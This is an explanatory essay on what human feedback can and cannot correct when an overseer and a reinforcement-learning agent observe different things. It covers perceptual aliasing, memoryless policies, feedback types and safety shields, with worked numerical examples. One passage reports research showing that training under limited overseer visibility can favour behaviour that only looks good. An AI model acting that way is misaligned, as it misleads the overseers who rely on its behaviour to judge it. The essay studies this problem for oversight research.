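# What feedback can fix when overseer and agent observe different things

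## The setting: one world seen by an agent and an overseer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving signals about how good they were. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for "good" in advance, so people provide the signals. They rate what the system did, show it what to do, or step in when it goes wrong. Developers train both language models and robots partly this way.

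The person giving feedback and the system receiving it often observe different things. Someone standing at a junction may notice an ambulance that a self-driving car misses, while a warehouse robot's force sensors may detect a weak shelf bracket that nobody on the floor can see. These differences limit what feedback can achieve. More feedback removes mistakes that come from too little learning, but even a patient, well-informed teacher may be unable to correct mistakes that come from missing information.

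The *agent* is the system that acts and learns from feedback. The *overseer* is whoever gives the feedback, usually a person but sometimes another program.

### States, observations and policies

Much of the theory starts from the Markov decision process, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the textbook definitions. A *state* is the full situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an *action*, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a moment is. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and the designer can choose to give later rewards less weight. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. The value of a policy is its average return, and training is a search for a policy of high value. Lang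 and colleagues attach the reward to the state alone, but comparing actions is easier with r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

Real agents choose actions using partial information about the state, such as camera images, sensor readings or the text of a prompt, rather than the state itself, as in the textbook picture. The information an agent receives about a state is its *observation*. An observation map, f, gives the agent's observation f(s) for each state s, and a separate map, g, gives what the overseer receives, g(s). The reward still depends on s. The agent's policy has the form π(a | f(s)), the probability of action a given the agent's observation, so a feature of the state can determine whether an action is good even if the agent doesn't observe it. A *hidden feature* is one that the overseer sees and the agent does not.

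*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with the same structure, in which each side gets its own observation of a single state. The model uses probabilities instead of fixed maps, so either side's observation can be noisy. A policy can also depend on the whole history of observations, as in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024). A *memoryless policy* uses only the current observation.

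The ambulance example comes from *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which describes a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car's internal description of the scene has no entry for an ambulance, so a scene with one looks the same to it as a scene without one. The car should pull over only when there is an ambulance, but it drives on in both cases. The overseer, whom Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an oracle, sees the real scene.

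Cars on public roads fail in similar ways. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports driverless vehicles that blocked the paths of ambulances or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares and smoke. It is unclear from these reports whether the software lacked the information or used it poorly. A camera may well have captured the flashing lights. The answer also depends on what counts as "what the agent receives". In the simulator story, the sensors may work perfectly, and the information is lost in the representation on which the policy acts. For the purposes of f, the observation excludes anything the policy cannot use even after further training.

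### Who sees more

Sometimes the overseer sees everything relevant that the agent sees, and more. Emmons and colleagues define this strictly, saying that the agent has no private information if its observation is a function of the overseer's. Garber and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, calling the agent's observations redundant if they carry no information about the state beyond what the overseer's observation provides. For example, if the agent sees a blurred copy of the overseer's picture with random static added, its observations are redundant even though the overseer cannot predict the exact static. Neither definition requires the overseer to see the full state.

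The agent can also observe things that the overseer doesn't, which may be the more familiar arrangement with software agents. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT's web browsing, where users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the pages the model consulted. They prove that training in this situation can favour behaviour that only looks good. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 on average to the operator if the shelf is sound, and −840 if the bracket is about to give way. The robot can detect which is the case with its sensors, but the operator knows only that brackets are bad 30% of the time. She therefore values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Because this is above zero, she allows the grab, even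 when the robot has detected the hazard.

Finally, each side may see something that the other misses. In an example by Garber and colleagues, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running but cannot tell which version the code suits, and the assistant knows the reverse. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

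| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always leaves the decision to the user, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and consults the user only about the new code. Someone who saw both facts would run the code only when it fits and average 2, so neither party can replace the other.

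This mixed case is probably the usual one in robotics. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that an overseer may have complementary sensors instead of better ones: lidar, which measures distance with laser light, senses shape but not colour, and a camera senses colour but not three-dimensional shape. A follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), treats the human as having blind spots too, and its method passes control between human and agent. Even so, a decision often depends on a single feature. A driving instructor cannot measure the distance to the kerb as well as the car can, but if the decision depends only on whether an ambulance is coming, and the instructor can see it, the overseer sees more of what matters for that decision.

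An agent can also be ignorant of what the overseer wants, which is easily confused with ignorance of a hidden feature. Tong's operator privately knows how she weighs speed against breakages, and Emmons and colleagues likewise give the human private knowledge of the reward function. In both models these preferences stay fixed while the agent acts, so evidence about them accumulates, and what the agent learns about the operator's taste for risk on Monday still holds on Tuesday. A hidden feature can change, so the agent can't infer from an ambulance's presence on Monday whether one is behind it now.

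### Four kinds of feedback

Overseers can pass on what they know in several forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines the main ones for sequences of states and actions.

A *score* is a number for one stretch. For example, the overseer watches the car drive on in front of an ambulance and gives it a 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. In a *comparison*, the overseer judges which of two stretches is better, or that they are equally good. A *demonstration* is a stretch that the overseer produces to show good behaviour, regardless of what the agent did. For example, the overseer drives the route and pulls over when the ambulance appears. A *correction* replaces part of the agent's own behaviour with something better. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' version, the overseer watches the agent act, stops it at an unacceptable action and names another,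 and the agent takes silence as approval.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a broader survey, draws two distinctions that help classify the four. Feedback can evaluate behaviour or tell the agent how to behave, and it can address one piece of behaviour on its own or compare it with another.

| | Stands alone | Relates one behaviour to another |
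|---|---|---|
| Evaluates | Score | Comparison |
| Instructs | Demonstration | Correction |

The survey also covers descriptions, such as the general rule that certain wooden surfaces need a special cleaner, and unintended signals, such as a grimace.

The overseer bases all of this feedback on g(s), but the agent can only associate it with f(s). For example, if a scene contains an ambulance, the overseer takes it into account when scoring the car's behaviour, but the agent receives the score with an observation in which no ambulance appears.

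Feedback can shape the policy directly, when the agent learns to imitate a demonstration, or through a *reward model*, a second system that learns to predict the overseer's judgements and then supplies rewards during training. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues train reward models on every type of feedback. When the feedback is a score, the model learns to match it. The other types are turned into pairs, and the model learns to rank the preferred stretch above the other one, the corrected stretch above the original, and the demonstration above random behaviour.

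Developers usually combine several kinds of feedback. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of language-model training, describes a common sequence. The model first imitates demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. It then learns from comparisons between pairs of its own answers, judged by people or, often, by a small neural network that predicts human preferences. Finally, it attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. In this stage the program is the overseer, and its feedback is a score. In robotics, Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes from demonstrations, corrections and rewards for the outcome.

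### Training the agent and helping it while it acts

An overseer can also help with the decision at hand. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's driverless taxis routinely send requests for information to remote staff, whose advice the cars may use or reject. About 70 such staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and they did not watch the cars continuously. After an inquiry into seven companies in the industry, the US senator Edward Markey (2026) reported that remote operators generally give guidance or approvals and do not drive the vehicle.

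In the notation above, training changes π but not f. After training, the agent must still choose based on f(s), without the overseer. Help during operation, however, adds to what the agent receives. Emmons and colleagues model a channel from human to assistant by expanding the assistant's observation into a pair consisting of what it sees and the message. The message "ambulance behind you" lets the agent distinguish two situations that it previously could not, without retraining.

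Garber and colleagues prove that if the overseer sees more than the agent, is rational, and can answer without any downside, leaving the decision to the overseer is at least as good as letting the agent decide. When nobody is available to ask, the agent has to rely on the feedback it received in training.

A single intervention can both rescue the task in progress and provide training data. When Physical Intelligence's robot makes a mistake, an expert takes over by remote control, and the company later trains the robot on the recording. The rescue benefits from everything the expert can see at the time, but the training can only teach the robot to respond to its own observations.

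### The ambulance in numbers

A small version of the driving case illustrates these quantities. The car makes only one decision, so it has no history and the reward is the whole return. Its observation is the same whether or not an ambulance is present, but the overseer can see whether there is one. Of the situations that produce this observation, 10% contain an ambulance. The scenario comes from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, but the payoffs and the 10% are invented for illustration, and ambulances are far less frequent on real roads.

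| Action | No ambulance (90%) | Ambulance (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep driving | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Slow down | 0.6 | −1 | 0.44 |
| Pull over | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The expected value of an action is its average payoff over the two states, each weighted by its frequency:

- Keep driving: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1
- Slow down: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.44
- Pull over: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

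Someone who sees the full state can keep driving when the road is clear and pull over when the ambulance is there, which earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. This is the *informed optimum*, the best result possible with full knowledge of the state. The car cannot follow that rule because it cannot tell whether the ambulance is there. Its best fixed action is to slow down, which earns 0.44 on average. Choosing at random between actions does not help, since the result is a weighted average of the three expected values and cannot exceed the largest of them.

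The car's best action depends on how common ambulances are. If a share p of the identical-looking situations contains one, keeping going is worth 1 − 11p, slowing down 0.6 − 1.6p, and pulling over p. The car does best to keep going when p is below about 4%, pull over when it is above about 23%, and slow down in between. An overseer who can see the road would never choose to slow down, whether or not there is an ambulance.

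## Perceptual aliasing: different situations that look the same to the agent

The car in the ambulance example makes a single decision, but most agents make many in sequence and learn how good a situation is partly from the situations that follow it. When two states look the same to such an agent, the resulting errors can spread well beyond those two states.

Different states that give the agent the same observation are *aliased states*. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named the problem *perceptual aliasing* while working on simulated robots that attend to only a few objects at a time. Their definition also includes cases where one arrangement of blocks produces several internal descriptions, depending on which block the robot attends to, but the harm comes from cases where one description stands for several arrangements.

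In *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, Chrisman (1992) describes a robot that can see only forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way. Chrisman uses "perceptual aliasing" only for situations that look the same but need different responses, while Whitehead and Ballard count every overlap, including harmless ones.

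### How a merged state spoils its neighbours

Many learning methods store a value for each action in each situation, an estimate of the return from that point on. After every step, the method moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the stored value of the next situation, where γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. *Q-learning*, a standard method of this kind, assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest stored value in the next situation. Because each stored value depends on other stored values, an error in one can spread to others.

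Whitehead and Ballard show this with a corridor of seven states, numbered 0 to 6, and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right. It gets a reward of 5,000 for entering the goal and no reward otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The best policy is always to move right, so the true value is 5,000 one step from the goal, 4,000 two steps away, and 20% lower with each further step. If states 2 and 5 look the same, the agent has only one entry for both, which settles somewhere between their true values of 2,048 and 4,000.

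The shared value M depends on how often the agent visits each state. An agent that always moves right visits both equally often, so M must equal the average of what follows them, 0.8 times the value of state 3 for one and 4,000 for the other. State 3 is two steps before state 5, so its value is 0.8 × 0.8 × M. This gives M = ½ × (0.512M + 4,000), or about 2,688.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
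|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True value | 1,311 | 1,638 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Learned value | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 5,000 |

The agent can identify states 0, 1, 3 and 4 unambiguously, but all four values are wrong. The worst consequence is in state 3, where the left neighbour now looks worth 2,688 and the right one only 2,151, so the agent turns back. According to its stored values, it will land two steps from the goal, but it lands in state 2, five steps away.

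Once the agent starts turning back, it rarely reaches state 5. The shared value then falls, the false peak disappears, and moving right looks better again. The agent then returns to state 5, and the false peak reappears. Whitehead and Ballard found that the system moves from policy to policy without settling, even if it starts with the optimal policy.

Every reward in this example is correct, so better feedback about the goal would not help. The agent doesn't need to tell states 2 and 5 apart, since moving right is best in both. It could follow a perfect policy despite the aliasing, but the aliasing stops the learning method from keeping that policy.

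### Two states, two actions and four returns

Aliasing can also make good policies unavailable to the agent. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan illustrated this with a nearly minimal example in their 1994 paper, *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. These processes, usually called POMDPs, are Markov decision processes in which the agent receives observations instead of states.

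The example has two states that look the same to the agent and two actions, A and B. A is the right action in one state, and B is the right action in the other. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, of which the first step contributes 1 and all later steps 9.

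| Policy | Payoffs | Return |
|---|---|---:|
| Sees the state | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Always the same action, lucky start | 1, −1, −1, … | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Flips a fair coin each step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Alternates A and B, unlucky start | −1, 1, 1, … | −1 + 9 = 8 |

An agent that can tell the two states apart gets 10 at best. An agent that must always respond to the same observation with the same action gets −8 at best, because its first success takes it to the state where that action is wrong, and it stays there. Merging the two states therefore lowers the best return by 18. Singh and colleagues point out that the loss has no upper limit. With payoffs of 1,000 and −1,000, it would be 18,000. Performance can therefore drop sharply even when the agent's view gets only a little worse.

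Flipping a coin raises the return from −8 to 0. Randomness helps here because the agent's choices determine which state it faces next, and an agent that always picks the same action ends up in the state where that action fails. It didn't help the car, whose choice had no effect on how often ambulances appear. If the agent picks A with probability p, its long-run average payoff is −(2p − 1)² per step, which is −1 for either fixed action and peaks at 0 when p = ½. The coin flip is therefore the best any memoryless policy can do in the long run, but its return is still 10 below the informed optimum.

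Alternating earns at least 8. It requires the agent to remember only its last action, and this one bit of memory recovers nearly all the lost reward. If both starting states are equally likely, alternating earns 9 on average. No agent that starts without knowing its state can do better on average, because its first move is a guess and alternating already earns the maximum on every later move.

Randomness also helps in larger problems. *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, by Williams and Singh, tests a queue in which the agent assigns jobs to three servers and sees only the type of the waiting job, not how full each server is. The best fixed rule sends each job type to the server built for it and places 87% of jobs. A learned random policy placed 95% because it spread the load. In a small grid world where the agent senses only nearby walls, the best fixed rule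 earned a reward of 0.024 per step, a random policy earned 0.047, and a method with memory earned 0.12.

With full observation, one policy is best in every state at once, but aliasing may leave no such policy. Singh and colleagues give an example in which two recognisable starting points lead into a pair of aliased states, where the agent's choice yields a reward of 100 or −100. Action A is right after one starting point and B after the other, so anything that improves the agent's results from one worsens them from the other. An overseer who watches only the runs from one starting point could therefore train the agent to fail on the rest. Singh and colleagues propose judging a policy by its average reward per time step, which weights each situation by how often it arises.

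### One-step learning and whole returns

If an observation x has several states behind it, the natural value for x is the average of their true values, weighted by how often each one occurs when the agent receives x:

V(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · V(s)

Singh and colleagues proved that a common learning method arrives at something else. The method, TD(0), estimates how good a given policy is by moving each value towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the next observation. Under aliasing, and provided that the agent keeps visiting every state, its values converge to the solution of

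V(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · [R(s) + γ Σ P(x′ | s) · V(x′)]

where R(s) is the average reward in state s, x′ is the next observation, and the inner sum runs over all the observations that could come next. The trouble lies in V(x′). It averages over every state that could be behind x′, however the agent got there, so it discards what the agent's route would have revealed.

Their six-state example isolates the effect. Two states that the agent can tell apart each lead, with no reward, to a different member of an aliased pair. One member of the pair gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 0. If both routes are equally common and γ is 0.9, then, counting only this reward, the aliased observation is worth 1 on average. TD(0) therefore assigns both earlier states a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Their true values are 1.8 and 0, and the agent could have learned the difference because it can see which route it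 is on.

Q-learning inherits the problem, and its result under aliasing also depends on how the agent behaved while learning, since that behaviour sets how often each hidden state occurs. In the two-state problem, suppose the agent explores by choosing actions with a coin flip. Each action's average reward is then 0, and the equation of Singh and colleagues gives both actions a value of 0. Q-learning selects a single best action, so it has to break the tie, and either choice gives a return of −8 at best.

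A *Monte Carlo* method avoids the bias by not using the stored value of the next observation. Instead, it adds up the rewards that follow each visit to an observation and averages these totals over many visits. In the six-state example, this gives the two earlier states their correct values, 1.8 and 0. The aliased observation still gets 1, which is its correct average, but the agent still can't tell from it which state of the pair it is in. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, used this idea to build a learning algorithm that gradually adjusts the probability of each action. It improves the average reward until no small change helps, so it may stop short of the best memoryless policy.

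A parameter λ lets the learner compromise between the two approaches by setting how far it follows actual rewards before it relies on a stored value. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step learning, and λ = 1 gives learning from whole returns. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* reports that earlier experiments by Loch and Singh with this kind of look-ahead found the best fixed memoryless policy in several standard problems, and that the look-ahead seemed necessary.

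*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates two losses. The *policy-class gap* is how far the best policy available to the agent falls short of the ideal one, and the *learning gap* is how far the learned policy falls short of the best available one. In the paper's test problem, the agent must keep one quantity near zero while a hidden quantity keeps pushing it away. The best memoryless policy incurs a penalty only 10.4% higher than the ideal policy's, but one-step learning converges to a policy whose penalty is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy.

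The mechanism resembles the one in the corridor. The hidden push keeps the visible quantity wandering, but the value estimate can depend only on what the agent sees, so the persistence is modeled as an effect of the visible quantity. This makes large deviations look far worse than they are, and the agent corrects about fifteen times too strongly. When Gözel started six runs at the best memoryless policy, all six drifted away from it.

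Looking further ahead removed nearly all of the excess cost. Almost nothing changed up to λ = 0.95, and most of the gain came between 0.98 and 0.99. The right setting depends on how long the hidden quantity's influence lasts. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess was 29.6% in the standard problem but 3.9% when the hidden quantity faded twice as fast. The exact figures are specific to one simple family of problems, but standard deep reinforcement learning followed the same pattern on the same task. Poor performance under aliasing is therefore weak evidence that an agent observes too little to do the task.

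### When merging states does no harm

Whitehead and Ballard write that "perceptual aliasing can be a blessing or a curse." An agent that treated every change in detail as a new situation would have to learn what to do in each one separately. A robot stacking blocks gains nothing from a description that changes with every block on the far side of the table. Good descriptions merge states on purpose, but only some states can be merged safely.

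If one action is best in all the states behind each observation, a memoryless policy can take that action and achieve the informed optimum. The corridor satisfies this condition, but one-step learning still fails there, so the condition guarantees that an optimal memoryless policy exists, but not that the agent will learn it. Whitehead and Ballard therefore use a stricter condition, calling an internal state *consistent* if the best action is the same, and has the same value, in all the world states it represents. States 2 and 5 fail this test because moving right is worth 2,048 in one and 4,000 in the other.

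This gives a rough scale for aliased states:

| What the merged states share | Can a memoryless policy match the informed optimum? | Is one-step value learning safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, if this holds for every observation |
| The best action only | Yes | No, as in the corridor |
| No best action in common | No, if all of them occur | No |

Research on *state abstraction*, which deliberately merges states to make a problem smaller, studies rules of this kind. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier proposals together, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types. Andrew McCallum's 1993 method instead starts with a coarse description and adds a distinction only where it helps to predict reward. A robot using such a method would learn to distinguish "charger behind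 me" from "no charger behind me" if its reward depended on its battery, but it would not learn to distinguish wall colours that did not affect its reward.

Harmful aliasing also varies in severity. In the ambulance example the car loses 0.56 on average, and it would lose less if ambulances were rarer. Sometimes the overseer wants only acceptable behaviour, not necessarily the best. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a fixed rule can be acceptable in every state exactly when the states that produce each observation have an acceptable action in common. This condition is also relevant to which errors feedback can correct. The shared action can often be a cautious one. For example, if a robot cannot tell whether a shelf is sound, leaving the heavy box on the floor may be acceptable either way.

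### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

Even when a good memoryless policy exists, finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best fixed memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. This is true even if the designer knows exactly how the world works. With the same knowledge and full observation, efficient methods can find the best policy, because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. With aliasing, the choices depend on each other, because changing the action at one observation changes which hidden states the agent meets at all the others.

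Allowing random policies doesn't make the search easier. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for an agent that observes nothing and chooses actions with the same probabilities at every step. If the agent must instead repeat a single action, the problem is trivial, because one can try each action.

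The proof starts from a puzzle known to be hard, finding the largest group of points in a network with no direct links between them, and turns it into a control problem. Each point is a state, and each action moves the agent to the point it is named after. A move is penalized if it goes to a linked point or stays in place. A blind agent does best by moving to each point in the largest unlinked group with equal probability, so a fast way to find the best probabilities would also solve the puzzle quickly.

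Planning is even harder when the agent can use its whole history. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) gives the standard result that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. The class PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. This is one reason researchers still work on memoryless policies. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy with only limited randomness, which shrinks the space to search.

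These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. But a learner can also settle on a policy that is worse than the best one available to it. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies problems with several local optima of different value, where a learner that improves step by step can end at any of them depending on where it starts. With full observation, the spread in value was essentially zero. Under partial observation, two training runs with the same feedback can therefore produce agents of different quality, and the worse agent might have done better without observing anything more.

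For some tasks, searching for the best fixed rule is pointless because even that rule is useless. Kaelbling (1996) describes an agent that would take an infinite number of steps on average to reach a printer under any fixed memoryless rule. Such an agent needs randomness or, better, a way to tell the situations apart.

### What looking and remembering restore

An agent can sometimes tell aliased states apart by collecting more information before it acts. For example, the robot with the charger behind it could turn round. Whitehead and Ballard built a system that learns where to look while it learns what to do. After each physical action, their simulated robot shifts its attention four times and collects up to five descriptions of the same scene. It then acts on the description with the highest predicted return.

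A misleading description often produces a value estimate that is too high, as the merged state in the corridor did, so the system needs a way to reject such descriptions. If the result of an action falls short of the estimate, the method resets the estimate to zero, which lets the robot try other descriptions. In a world without chance events, a description that hides a relevant difference will sooner or later produce an overestimate, while a faithful one eventually stops doing so, and the robot gradually learns to rely on descriptions that show the relevant differences.

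The test task was to pick up the one green block in a pile of four. At first the robot failed to do this within its 30-step limit on almost every pile. After 1,000 piles it failed less than 5% of the time and needed about a quarter more steps than the optimum. It had mainly learned to keep its attention on the green block, because the number of blocks on top of it determines what to do next.

Whitehead and Ballard acknowledge that their method relies on a world without chance, since a single unlucky accident can wipe out the value of a good description and set off further resets. The method also requires at least one available view to show what matters. Their robot could not distinguish a stack of four blocks from a taller one, wherever it looked. It also had no memory, which they illustrate with a bus driver who hears the bell and must remember it until the next stop, when there is no longer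 any visible sign that it rang.

Memory can resolve aliasing of this kind, where the distinguishing information came earlier. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, uses the example of a cart that travels from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so each position along the track looks the same in both directions, and a cart without memory can't tell which way to go. One bit of memory is enough, because the cart can set it at the unloading point and clear it at the loading point, and the bit then indicates the direction. Peshkin and colleagues treat changing the bit as an action and reading it as part of the observation, so the agent learns when to change the bit in the same way as it learns when to turn.

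Chrisman's remedy is a predictive model that tracks things currently out of view. A robot that passed a charger and then drove forward can infer that the charger is behind it. The model keeps only the information from the past that the agent needs now, so the agent doesn't have to store every observation.

An agent with memory can act on the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, instead of only the current observation f(s). Two states are then aliased only if they can follow the same history. The results about memoryless policies still apply, with a history in place of a single observation. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. An agent with 30 possible observations has 900 possible pairs of them and 27,000 triples. If the agent remembers only the last few steps, the relevant event may also have happened before them. In the experiments of *The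 Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, policies with two steps of memory still showed a much larger spread between optima than policies with full observation.

Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that some tasks require memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance of happening after one and a 10% chance after the other, and the agent must bet on whether it will happen. If the agent's memory treats the two histories alike, it must bet with the same probabilities after both, and it wins half the time on average across the two. An agent that distinguished them could win 90% of the time. The theorem gives a general lower bound on the agent's losses, which rises the more often it merges histories that call for opposite confident bets, whatever else it does well. So an agent that performs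 well on such tasks must distinguish those histories internally.

An agent may not use information even when it is available. Gözel gave some agents the last 32 observations, enough to estimate the hidden quantity, and trained them alongside memoryless ones. At λ = 0.9, both kinds ended with costs about 45% above those of the best memoryless policy. At λ = 0.99, both came close to that policy, but no run of either kind beat it. Gözel notes that this result comes from one setup and that an earlier implementation did show a benefit from memory. Still, a developer who adds memory and sees no improvement cannot conclude that past observations contain nothing useful.

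Both remedies require evidence of the hidden feature that the agent either observed earlier or can find by looking. The car in the ambulance example has no such evidence, because its internal description leaves ambulances out of everything it sees or remembers.

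## Which errors feedback can correct and which it cannot

An overseer could score, demonstrate and correct the car's decisions for years without teaching it to pull over for ambulances and keep driving otherwise. The argument for this has three premises and applies to any agent:

1. Training changes only the policy π, not which observation a state produces.
2. Aliased states share one entry in the policy, so the agent takes each action with the same probability in all of them.
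3. At some observation, no single action is acceptable in every state behind it.

When an agent gets the same observation in several states and no action is acceptable in all of them, any policy π will sometimes act unacceptably in at least one of those states. If all of the states occur, no amount of feedback can remove every error. This is true of any form of feedback, because all training works by changing π.

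Choosing at random only shifts errors from one state to another. Every action is unacceptable in at least one of the states, so the agent's error probabilities in those states add up to at least 1. With two states, an agent that errs 30% of the time in one must err at least 70% of the time in the other. If a share p of the cases belongs to one state and the rest to the other, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This minimum is highest at p = ½, where every rule errs at least half the time. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, derives the same formula for two states that each have one right action.

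Huang also gives a general formula for the cost of aliasing in a single decision. Written with rewards, the cost at observation x is

Σₛ P(s | x) · maxₐ r(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) · r(s, a)

In the first term, the agent chooses the best action separately in each state, while in the second it must choose one action for all of them. For the car, the difference is 1.0 − 0.44 = 0.56. The difference is zero exactly when the states that occur with x share a best action. Huang calls the case where they don't an *action conflict* and notes that the formula is a standard result in decision theory.

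A *correctable error* is one that some policy based only on the agent's observations would avoid. However, errors at the same observation have to be judged together. If a car can't tell when an ambulance is behind it, always pulling over would keep it from driving on in front of one, but would also make it stop on every clear road.

### The test: intersecting the acceptable actions

By the condition from *Global Coherence*, the agent can avoid all errors at an observation exactly when some action is acceptable in every state that could produce that observation. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, use a stricter version of this test that counts only optimal actions. If some action is optimal whatever the value of a feature, the agent can ignore that feature at that point.

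The result depends on what the overseer accepts. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept an action if its value falls short of the best available value by less than a chosen margin. A strict overseer accepts only the best action, and a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes. In the ambulance example, the best payoff is 1 in both states, which gives these shortfalls:

| Action | No ambulance | Ambulance | Larger of the two |
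|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep driving | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Slow down | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pull over | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an action is acceptable if its payoff is within 0.5 of the best. On a clear road the car may keep driving or slow down, but with an ambulance present it may only pull over. No action is acceptable in both situations, so the car must act unacceptably in at least 10% of cases. Keeping going and slowing down both achieve this minimum, but the error lowers the payoff by 11 if the car keeps going and by 2 if it slows down, so counting errors is not enough to choose between them.

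If the margin is 1 instead, pulling over is acceptable in both states, so feedback can remove every error. The overseer has relaxed the standard, but the car observes the same things as before. The smallest margin that makes some action acceptable in both states is the lowest number in the last column.

Small shortfalls add up in tasks with many steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that falls short by 1 at every step can lose 10 in total, so a margin that seems reasonable for one decision may be too loose for a long task.

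As in the corridor, a shared action doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to use it. In a small example by Jong and Stone, the agent first chooses between a route that gives no reward and leads to a state worth 3, and a route that gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. The two later states share a best action, but once they are merged, both routes seem to lead to the same place. The agent therefore takes the immediate reward and ends with 2 instead of 3.

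The test can also indicate a conflict that does not exist. In one training run, Jong and Stone obtained estimates of 3.00 and 2.60 for two equally good actions. Anyone who recorded only which action had the higher estimate would have concluded that the agent needed the hidden feature. They therefore repeat the learning 25 times and check whether the difference is statistically reliable.

### Never unacceptable or best on average

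With a margin of 1, pulling over is the only action that is never unacceptable, but it earns just 0.1 on average. Slowing down earns 0.44 on average, but falls short by 2 whenever there is an ambulance. An overseer who insists that the car never act unacceptably therefore gives up an average of 0.34 per decision.

A designer has to know how often each state occurs to find the best action on average, but can rule out unacceptable actions knowing only which states are possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to build a *shield*, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. The system tracks every state the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far, and the shield allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding all forbidden states afterwards.

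Carr and colleagues rely on a theorem that whether a safe course of action exists depends only on which states are possible. A designer can therefore build a shield without knowing any probabilities, but must include every transition that can happen, because omitting one voids the guarantee. In their experiments, agents without a shield made unsafe choices even when given the list of possible states as an extra input. Tracking these lists can take a lot of computation, so *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits their size.

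Language models face the same choice between aims when people with different purposes send identical requests. The model can't see the sender's purpose, though an overseer may learn it later. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. Claude's decisions are then "more like policies than individual choices".

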